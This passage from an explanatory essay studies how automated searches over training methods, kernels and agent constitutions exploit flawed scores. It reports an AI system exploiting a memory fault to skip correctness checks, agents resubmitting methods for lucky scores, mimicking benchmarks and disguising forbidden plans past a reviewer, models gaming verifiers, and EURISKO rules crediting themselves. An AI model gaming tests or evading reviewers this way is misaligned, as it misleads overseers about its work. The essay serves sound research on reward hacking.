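In the other case, Sakana published its results before anyone had noticed the exploit. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to produce CUDA kernels, small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company said the kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases this let it avoid the check for correct results. *Sakana AI Claims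 Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted the exploit. The project's page now carries a revised paper, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which describes exploitable loopholes and too little variety of conditions in existing tests for such kernels, and introduces a stricter benchmark.

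The AI CUDA Engineer would have gone on record as a success if nobody outside the company had looked. Reports like these show that current systems produce exploits on tasks as different as geometry and memory management. But like the older anecdotes, they come mostly from builders who noticed a problem. They leave out missed exploits, so they can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports exploits in runs with the stronger of two models and none with the weaker, but these counts also leave out any exploits its detector didn't flag.

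Anyone with the right chip can run a kernel and compare its output with the correct one. Other results are much harder to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing AI safety research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. They base this on the nature of the tasks and do not measure how often it happens. People who review evolved norms would face the same difficulty.

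### A search for better-behaved models

In the laboratory case closest to a norm search, the score measures good conduct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and power seeking. The agents were searching for training methods for a single model rather than rules for a group, as in a norm search, but both searches keep whatever makes AI systems score well on a test of behaviour.

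For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and a shared leaderboard, wrote a program that trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The results and code went to a forum where the other agents could build on them, so a good method could have many descendants, as in an evolutionary search. The evaluator used three to five benchmarks, and for each one it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

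closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score on benchmark b, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these values. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

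The gains also held on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen, where the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method with the best held-out result and tried it on models up to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the held-out results because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods and didn't use Petri for any choice.

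Good scores on one or even several benchmarks did not guarantee good results on other tests. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is a concern for anyone who scores norms in a single game. When the researchers accepted only unusual methods, the winners scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audit the winning method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

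The best methods also outscored every proposal from 28 experienced human researchers, on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people had proposed something. This is weaker evidence that search beats writing methods by hand than it seems, because the people submitted only one or occasionally two ideas each and couldn't revise them after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error whose standard deviation was two points, the top one would look about five points better than it really was.

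Some agents tried to use this noise. The researchers had a monitor read the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

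The 2.4% rate is low, but it comes from a heavily guarded search. The agents never saw the test questions, the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data, and a second model had to approve their code before it ran. The rate also counts only what the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

None of these checks shows whether the trained models behave as well outside a test. A method could score well by making a model better at recognising an evaluation and behaving well in it, much like the rule "Keep the peace while an observer is logged in". Chen and colleagues guarded against this in some later experiments. In one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. The trained model reached 65% on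 the Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. In the main experiments on small models, the evaluator disqualified methods only for reducing capability, so some of the improvement could have come from models learning to recognise tests.

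## Theory: why selection finds faults in a test

We can't estimate from the case reports how often to expect an exploit. Probability theory gives part of the answer, because some of its results hold for any procedure that scores candidates and keeps the best.

### Lucky scores

Suppose a search produces 90 constitutions that are all equally good and tries each one in two runs of the game. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average of two runs has a standard deviation of 0.05/√2, or about 0.035. The highest of 90 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.47 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about

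2.47 × 0.035 ≈ 0.087

If every constitution is really worth 0.50, the search will report a winner at about 0.59, and its whole lead is luck.

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the top-scoring candidate's score tends to be too high even when every score is unbiased, meaning right on average. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. For equally good candidates, it is about 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and about two with 30, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

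The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice itself can be sound even though the estimate of its value is wrong. When candidates really differ, selection still helps and the bias shrinks. In a 2007 correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three alternatives. When the true values are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best alternative gets the highest score 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. If the true values of the 90 constitutions vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's score will be about 0.15 above the average, and its true value about 0.10 above.

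Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate of how much the candidates differ. In the last example, two thirds of any lead is real on average, so the adjusted estimate of a 0.15 lead is 0.10. The adjustment changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others, for instance because some candidates had fewer runs. A simpler remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new scores. For example, the score of the best constitution that Kumar and colleagues evolved fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on further runs.

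### Rare exploits

A lucky constitution is usually harmless, but an exploit may not be. If each candidate independently has a chance p of containing an exploit, then N candidates contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit (p = 0.001), a search of 90 candidates has about a 9% chance of including at least one, and a search of 10,000 has more than a 99.9% chance. A small search that finds no exploits is therefore weak evidence that a large search with the same game and score will find none. Finding no exploit in 90 candidates is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, since at that rate one search in 16 would still find none. A search of 10,000 candidates at that rate would include about 300 exploits.

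The formula is only a rough guide for evolutionary search, because candidates are not independent. If part of an exploit raises the score a little, selection copies it, and the next generation is more likely to complete it. But the population may also settle on a local optimum that doesn't use the bug, and never reach the exploit.

An exploit must also score higher than the honest candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model. Two are ordinary, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each has a 49% chance of appearing. The third is a hack with a 2% chance and a quality of 0.4. A faulty score gives the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack narrowly scores highest. An answer drawn at random has an average quality of 0.743, compared with 0.4 for the hack.

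The paper uses these numbers to study a training method, but they apply equally well to plain selection. If we draw four answers and keep the one with the highest score, average quality rises to about 0.84, because the better ordinary answer usually appears and the hack seldom does. If we draw 100 and select the same way, average quality falls to about 0.47, which is worse than picking at random, because the hack now appears 87% of the time and gets the highest score whenever it does.

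Exploiting a fault in a test doesn't require understanding it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that exploitation depends on whether a method can produce the behaviour and favour it. Suppose a scorer rewards long answers without properly checking that they are correct. Training can make a model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest candidates, and a search over prompts can add an instruction to elaborate. A norm search is most like the search over prompts, since a constitution is part of the agents' prompt.

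### Scores that come apart from the goal

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Let G be the goal and M the measure.

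In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure M is the goal G plus noise. The optimizer's curse is an instance of this variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, M follows G among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. Groups that fight less in the wood game may usually cooperate more, but a constitution that keeps every agent alone in its own corner would prevent both fighting and cooperation.

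The causal variant occurs when something correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a score learned from examples may reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, agents have their own goals and act on what they know about the measure. This was not expected in the 2022 paper's experiments, because the models were not capable enough. By 2026, some agents in Chen and colleagues' study were disguising forbidden plans to get them past a reviewer. In a norm search, both the model proposing the rules and the agents subject to them could do something similar.

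This classification doesn't tell a designer whether a particular score is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, and J(π) is the expected reward of policy π. A score and a goal are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_score(π) < J_score(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′)

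Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the result worse. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a choice of rooms with a higher score is never worth less. A score that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). In this setting, a designer can leave things out of the score as long as together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. A score for the wood game that counts wood and fights leaves out fairness and honesty, and few people would say these matter less than a little extra wood.

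Skalse and colleagues prove that if agents can vary the probabilities of their actions freely, the only unhackable scores are trivial ones, which rate every policy the same, and ones that rank all policies exactly as the goal does. The same is true when only policies that score near the maximum are considered. If the set of policies is finite, however, some unhackable score exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. Constitutions up to a given length form a finite set, so with fixed agents such a score should exist for them. But the proof constructs the score from the true goal, which designers have trouble writing down.

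These theorems assume a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The test is also very strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to fail it. A search may never encounter that pair. The paper notes that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cites experiments with nine deliberately imperfect scores, five of which led to hacking. It recommends restricting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or using alternatives such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options.

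*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that suits norm search better. A score counts as hackable if optimising it gives a worse result than some baseline policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the goal is short commutes, the score is average speed and the baseline is typical human driving. For norms, the natural baseline would be the hand-written rules people would otherwise use.

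### How large the errors can get

Whether more selection eventually does harm depends largely on how the errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and first assumes that the two are independent. If both are normally distributed, selecting for higher scores keeps increasing G, although the score gradually becomes less informative among the top candidates.

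The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike height. If G is limited to between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, stricter selection at first raises G, then lowers it, until G is no better than with no selection at all. This happens because G cannot be large enough to produce a very high score, so such a score indicates a very large error.

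El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a search can safely be when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The search should then keep at least the top 49% with a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14% with 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their corresponding limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one candidate in 50 billion. We therefore can't conclude from a correlation measured on ordinary candidates that a score is safe to optimise, unless we also know something about the largest errors.

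They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system shows. The test underestimated how strongly tastes would shift, but its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true results. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value was 56,539. Feedback made the error large because the algorithm changed the user its results depended on. Norms also change the groups that live under them, so a similar error is possible when selecting norms, although one simple simulation can't show how likely it is.

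Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtain similar results when G has no upper limit. With light-tailed errors independent of the goal, selecting higher scores can raise the goal without limit. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the goal ends up no better than without selection. They also examined two models that score text, on samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. However, they think errors in practice are probably not independent of the goal.

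This matters because errors may be largest for the worst candidates. A harsh rule might look especially peaceful, for instance, because nobody dares to fight. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score among high scorers comes with about

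(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

extra points of the goal. This is always positive when the goal varies more than the error. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, with no covariance, each point of score brings 0.8 points of goal. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each point of score costs a quarter of a point of goal. Selection then does harm from the start, even without heavy tails. With a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is low, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the goal can sink to its minimum.

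Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 rules out enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded scores as a way to prevent the worst outcome. But a bounded score doesn't stop ordinary exploits, as the hack that scored 0.64 shows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general result about how hard one searches. However little information a designer can give about the true goal, some imperfect score will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a safe range exists, but not how many candidates in a norm search fall within it.

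### Predicting which exploit comes first

The chance p in the formula for rare exploits has so far been a guess. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from November 2026, measured something close to it. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. For each of 14 such patterns, the team calculated before training

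exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the untrained model produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. The training method, which was reinforcement learning rather than evolution, compares several answers to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time would be rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time would be rewarded about twice.

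The model almost never produced these patterns naturally. They made up 19 of 174,760 answers, and three training runs without any intervention showed no exploitation. The team therefore planted the patterns in the model's earlier training data at different rates. The model then exploited a pattern in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower false-positive rate or a lower propensity. The model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six.

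In the two runs where the team blocked the previously winning pattern, the model still exploited another one, but 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. This matches the evolutionary cases in which a repair revealed the next exploit. Exposure didn't predict what came later, since in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. A norm search might behave similarly in a game where honest cooperation rarely succeeds, because an exploit would have little competition. But the study covers one small model, known patterns and planted habits, so its numbers don't apply to norms.

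### How far norms resemble evolved bodies

A robot's genome sets the movements of its joints, and the simulated physics determines what happens as a result. A written norm has an effect only if a language model reads it and acts on it, and in LLM-driven evolution a language model also writes the norm. Whether the toppling robots are a good guide to norm search depends on what difference these models make.

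One view is that language models keep the search near sensible human rules. A random list of numbers can describe any body the simulator allows, but a language model has learned from human text, so most of its proposals resemble rules that people might adopt. The agents also interpret rules with some common sense. Told to put wood in the store before doing anything else, they may still stop to eat. The rarity of natural exploits in Lyu and colleagues' study fits this view. At the study's rate of 19 in 174,760, a search of 90 candidates would have about a 1% chance of containing an exploit, but a search of 10,000 would have a 66% chance.

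The opposing view is that a language model supplies knowledge of exploits. The text it learned from also describes cartels, rigged elections and companies that obey the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose, so a rule can be close to human practice and still be bad. As in the bug-fixing experiment, the model can write all the parts of such an arrangement at once.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models do bring exploits with them. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains listed, so an answer that simply named every eastbound train could pass. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning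 on automatically checked tasks, gave such answers, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 cases came from the harder half of the tasks.

Some answers put the list in the form of a general rule. A norm search might similarly produce "the third agent gathers and the fifth stands guard", which looks like a division of labour but works only because of where those agents start on one map. Helff and colleagues exposed the lists by renaming the trains, since a general rule still works under new names. When they trained a model with a checker that renamed the trains, it did not develop the shortcuts. The tendency to exploit therefore came at least partly from training, and a norm search could inherit it from the model it uses.

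Kwa and colleagues' work also weakens the argument that a search is safe if it stays close to an ordinary language model. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can behave normally almost all the time and still raise its average score greatly. An exploit worth a million points adds 100 points to the average even if the model uses it only once in 10,000 answers. The argument is stronger when the score can't exceed 1, because an exploit that rare would then add at most 0.0001. But evolution edits constitutions repeatedly, so although each one may be close to its parent, after 50 generations the latest can be far from anything the model would have written at the start.

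The language models change which exploits are likely, but selection still favours whatever scores well. Extending exposure to norms would add a third factor, because a rule has to be proposed, the agents have to act on it harmfully, and the result has to score well. If these probabilities were 1%, 30% and 50%, p would be 0.0015, and a search would have about a 13% chance of including such an exploit among 90 candidates and would almost certainly include one among 10,000. A model with better judgement could lower the first two factors, and one with more experience of beating automatic checkers could raise them.

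## Early searches over rules, and what repeating them showed

Researchers used computers to search over rules of behaviour decades before language models could write them. In the best-known case, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how a group with no central authority could come to enforce a norm against cheating. His paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) gave an encouraging answer, based on five short runs of each of two games. Other researchers repeated the work with more computing power and found that the answer depended partly on details he had not specified.

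### The norms game

Axelrod's simulation has 20 agents, each with two inherited traits. Boldness is an agent's readiness to cheat, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes an agent it sees cheating. Each trait takes one of eight values from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to cheat. The program draws a number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given other agent would see the cheating. The agent cheats if its boldness is higher than S. A cheater gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Each time an agent punishes a cheater, the punisher loses 2 points and the cheater loses 9.

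If everyone cheats and nobody punishes, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19 in every round, which leaves it 16 points worse off than if nobody had cheated. Each agent still does better by cheating, whether or not the others cheat.

After four rounds the program adds up the scores and makes a new generation. Agents scoring at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent is copied.

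Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with bold agents that hardly ever punished, two with little cheating and little punishment, and one with little cheating and a lot of punishment. He concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Punishment first drives out the bold agents, but punishers lose points and get no direct benefit, so vengefulness declines too. Cheating then becomes safe again. A lone punisher can't reverse the trend, because in a group where everyone else cheats it would lose about 19 points a round by punishing and take only about 4.5 from each cheater.

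Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. If an agent sees cheating and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents can now see this, again with probability S, and may punish the non-punisher. The punisher and the punished agent lose the same amounts as before. Axelrod assumed that an agent's vengefulness also sets its readiness to punish non-punishers. In all five runs of this metanorms game, vengefulness rose and cheating almost disappeared. Axelrod concluded that "the metanorms game can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

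### A million generations

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reimplemented both games from Axelrod's description and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Axelrod's conclusion about the norms game held up, because the norm collapsed in almost every run. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found. But it usually collapsed over the long term, so more runs of 100 generations would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

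The starting conditions also did not matter in the long run. Mutation can in principle turn any population into any other in a single generation, so the share of time that the game eventually spends in each state is the same from every starting point. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population of identical agents would never change, and the outcome would depend on the starting conditions.

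A short calculation shows how such a heavily enforced norm can fail. Evolution rewards doing better than the others, and a cheater gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, so it pulls ahead by 4. If everyone punishes all the cheating they see, the cheater then loses 9 × 19 × S = 171S points on average, while each of the others pays 2S. Cheating therefore pays only when

4 > 169S, or S < 4/169 ≈ 0.024

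Galan and Izquierdo find that a group in which everyone punishes and has a boldness of 4/169 is stable, meaning any single agent with different traits would do worse than the rest. But agents in such a group cheat only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that sees a cheat and lets it pass loses 9 × 18 × S = 162S points on average. When S is below about 0.012, this is less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. If boldness falls a little further, agents lose less by ignoring cheats than by punishing them, and vengefulness starts to decline.

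In the program, boldness moves in steps of one seventh and often settles at zero. When it does, nobody cheats, so all the agents score the same regardless of their vengefulness, which drifts up and down by chance. If a bold mutant appears when vengefulness happens to be low, its descendants take over.

This mechanism explains some odd results. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because a little cheating continued and agents that failed to punish it kept getting caught. Cutting the mutation rate to a tenth of its original value made the norm collapse sooner, because the population could drift for longer before a mutant cheated and gave the punishers an advantage again.

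The norm also depended on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent can gain 3 points by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for not punishing and the points an agent loses by imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. They consider the smaller penalties more realistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

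They also tried three other ways of choosing parents, all of which favour high scorers, as Axelrod intended. In one, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. Under this rule the norm collapsed quickly and almost certainly stays collapsed in the long run. All three methods involve more chance than Axelrod's method, so vengefulness drifts further.

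### How to treat a tie

Axelrod's description is ambiguous when every agent has the same score. The standard deviation is then zero, so every agent is both "at least one standard deviation above" the average and "at least one below" it. Galan and Izquierdo made two copies of each agent and deleted half of the 40 copies at random. They warned in a note that another choice could change the long-term results.

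Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, instead made one copy of each agent in a tie. After a million generations, the norm had collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs, or 13%. They put the figure for Galan and Izquierdo's version at nearly 70%. The random deletions in that version had caused large swings in vengefulness. In one generation where nobody cheated, the deletions cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55, though all the agents had done equally well.

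How the program handled ties largely determined whether this norm looked durable, even though tie handling has nothing to do with punishment or cooperation. It also affected the findings about mutation. Galan and Izquierdo had found that a lower mutation rate speeds up collapse, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw 20 collapses in 50 runs at a rate of 0.1% and none in 50 at 0.01%. This is probably because only mutation can make vengefulness drift when tied agents are copied exactly, so the norm stays in place when mutations are very rare.

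Axelrod's assumption that an agent punishes cheaters and non-punishers equally readily also mattered. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) treated the two tendencies as separate traits in a modified game with 2,000 agents. When every agent could watch every other, the readiness to punish non-punishers fell to zero in all simulations, because it loses an agent points and nobody is punished for lacking it. An occasional mutant could still enforce the norm on the others, because one agent could watch everybody. But part of the metanorm's apparent strength in Axelrod's game came from the link he had programmed between the two traits.

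A single successful run shows that a result is possible in one program. Repeating the run with new random numbers shows how often it happens, but five successes out of five are weaker evidence than they seem, because a norm that succeeds only 55% of the time would produce them in one experiment out of 20. Longer runs show whether the result lasts. Rewriting the program from its description can expose choices the original researchers didn't know they were making, which rerunning the same code can't do. Retesting a norm search's winning constitution in the same simulator can therefore catch a lucky score, but it can't reveal that the result depends on a detail such as how the program treats ties. Even if several versions of a game agree, that doesn't show that real groups behave like the game.

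### Rules that could change their own scores

Axelrod's agents consisted of two numbers and had no way to interfere with the scoring. The rules in EURISKO, a program Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983), had much more freedom. EURISKO searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and chip design, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "If an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Heuristics could be applied to other heuristics, so the program also searched over its own rules. It gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

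One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999. Douglas Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Some forty years later, OpenEvolve also failed to protect code that was meant to be off limits.

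Another new heuristic was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO happened to choose that heuristic as one of the first to delete.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat started the program with about 20 large, fairly fast ships, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated was best. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After many battles, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical exchange of fire, the enemy destroyed 15 of these ships and lost 5 of its own 20, so the enemy ran out of ships first.

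The fleet also contained a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found this design in a battle where one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that nothing could destroy. If a battle went badly, the tiny ship could hold off the enemy while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then restart. Lenat's opponent in the final of the 1981 national tournament surrendered when Lenat explained this to him. The organisers changed the rules and banned such repairs. EURISKO found other weaknesses in the new rules and won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

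Some of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat writes that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" and little that would apply to real naval design. This didn't matter to him because he wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been a serious problem if a navy had used the same search to choose its tactics.

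Lenat helped guide the search. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded ones he liked. He divides the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, though he says the program came up with all the innovative designs. The episode therefore shows what a search and an expert can find together in a long rulebook when the expert is helping to find loopholes rather than trying to close them.

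### A genetic algorithm for designing norms

In *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* (2015), Hjelmblom proposes using evolution to draft norms that a person then edits. In his example, three agents explore a grid of about 50 squares. Each agent moves one square at a time and prefers squares that no agent has visited, and the norms restrict its moves when others are near. A complete set has 24 norms, each with nine possible settings, which gives about 8 × 10²² combinations. A set's score is the average share of squares the agents visit on three grids of different shapes. Any set that leaves an agent with no permitted move scores zero.

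With no restrictions, the agents scored about 0.78. Over 100 generations of 100 candidates, the best score rose to just above 0.86, a gain of about three squares per run. It improved little after generation 25. The winning set contained at least one norm that could never apply, which had survived because it didn't lower the score.

Magnus Hjelmblom read the 14 candidates that scored above 0.85 and looked for what they had in common, rather than adopting the winner as it stood. Thirteen had a norm that amounted to "don't step onto another agent's square", and eleven had one against moving too close from a certain distance. These two norms alone gave two to three more squares than no norms, which was most of the benefit, and they are easy to understand. The agreement among the 14 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all came from one search and may have inherited the norms from a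 common ancestor. Agreement across several separate searches would be stronger evidence. Hjelmblom also didn't compare the norms with ones designed by hand.

### The metanorms game with language models

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) replaced Axelrod's agents with seven copies of GPT-4 that could talk. Each agent either took a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheated for about 30 more. All the agents then saw who had cheated and discussed it. During the discussion, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another, for any reason. The program therefore contained no metanorm, and the experiment tested whether one would form.

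In ten groups whose instructions made the agents both bold and vengeful, the results ranged from everyone punishing one another to no punishment at all. In two groups where nearly everyone cheated, other agents punished those that punished cheating, judging them to be disturbing the order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, but unlike Axelrod's, it protects cheating. In two other groups, a cheater punished an honest agent for punishing another cheater.

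The team also evolved the agents' personalities, each described in about ten words. GPT-4 rephrased the descriptions, and selection favoured those whose agents scored well. In five trials of 40 generations, one group ended up with a high proportion of cheaters, while two others eliminated them quickly. Horiguchi and colleagues say the outcome depends on the initial pool of personalities. A researcher who ran only one trial could have reported that language models evolve honest societies or dishonest ones, depending on the trial.

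The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as showing that language models can form metanorms through dialogue. The experiments show agents punishing one another over punishment, but they don't establish how often this supports honesty or whether it lasts. Axelrod's norm still looked secure after 100 generations, and these trials were even shorter.

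## Experiments that evolve constitutions for groups of AI agents

Horiguchi and colleagues evolved the agents' personalities and kept the rules of their game fixed. In Constitutional Evolution, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kumar and colleagues instead kept the agents the same and evolved their constitution.

### The game and the score

Six language-model agents live on a six-by-six grid. Three form the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood for its building, and three form the Market team, which needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. An agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. Each turn it takes one action. It can move one square, gather a unit of a resource, deposit what it carries, give something away, send a message, rest, try to steal, or attack. Stealing works 40% of the time, and an attack kills the target 25% of the time.

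The game lasts 40 turns. After every tenth turn, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least so far, which makes four removals in all.

The Stability Score for a game is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average progress of the two building projects. V is survival, the share of the six agents still alive at the end. C is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The Overseer leaves at most two of the six agents alive, so the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.6.

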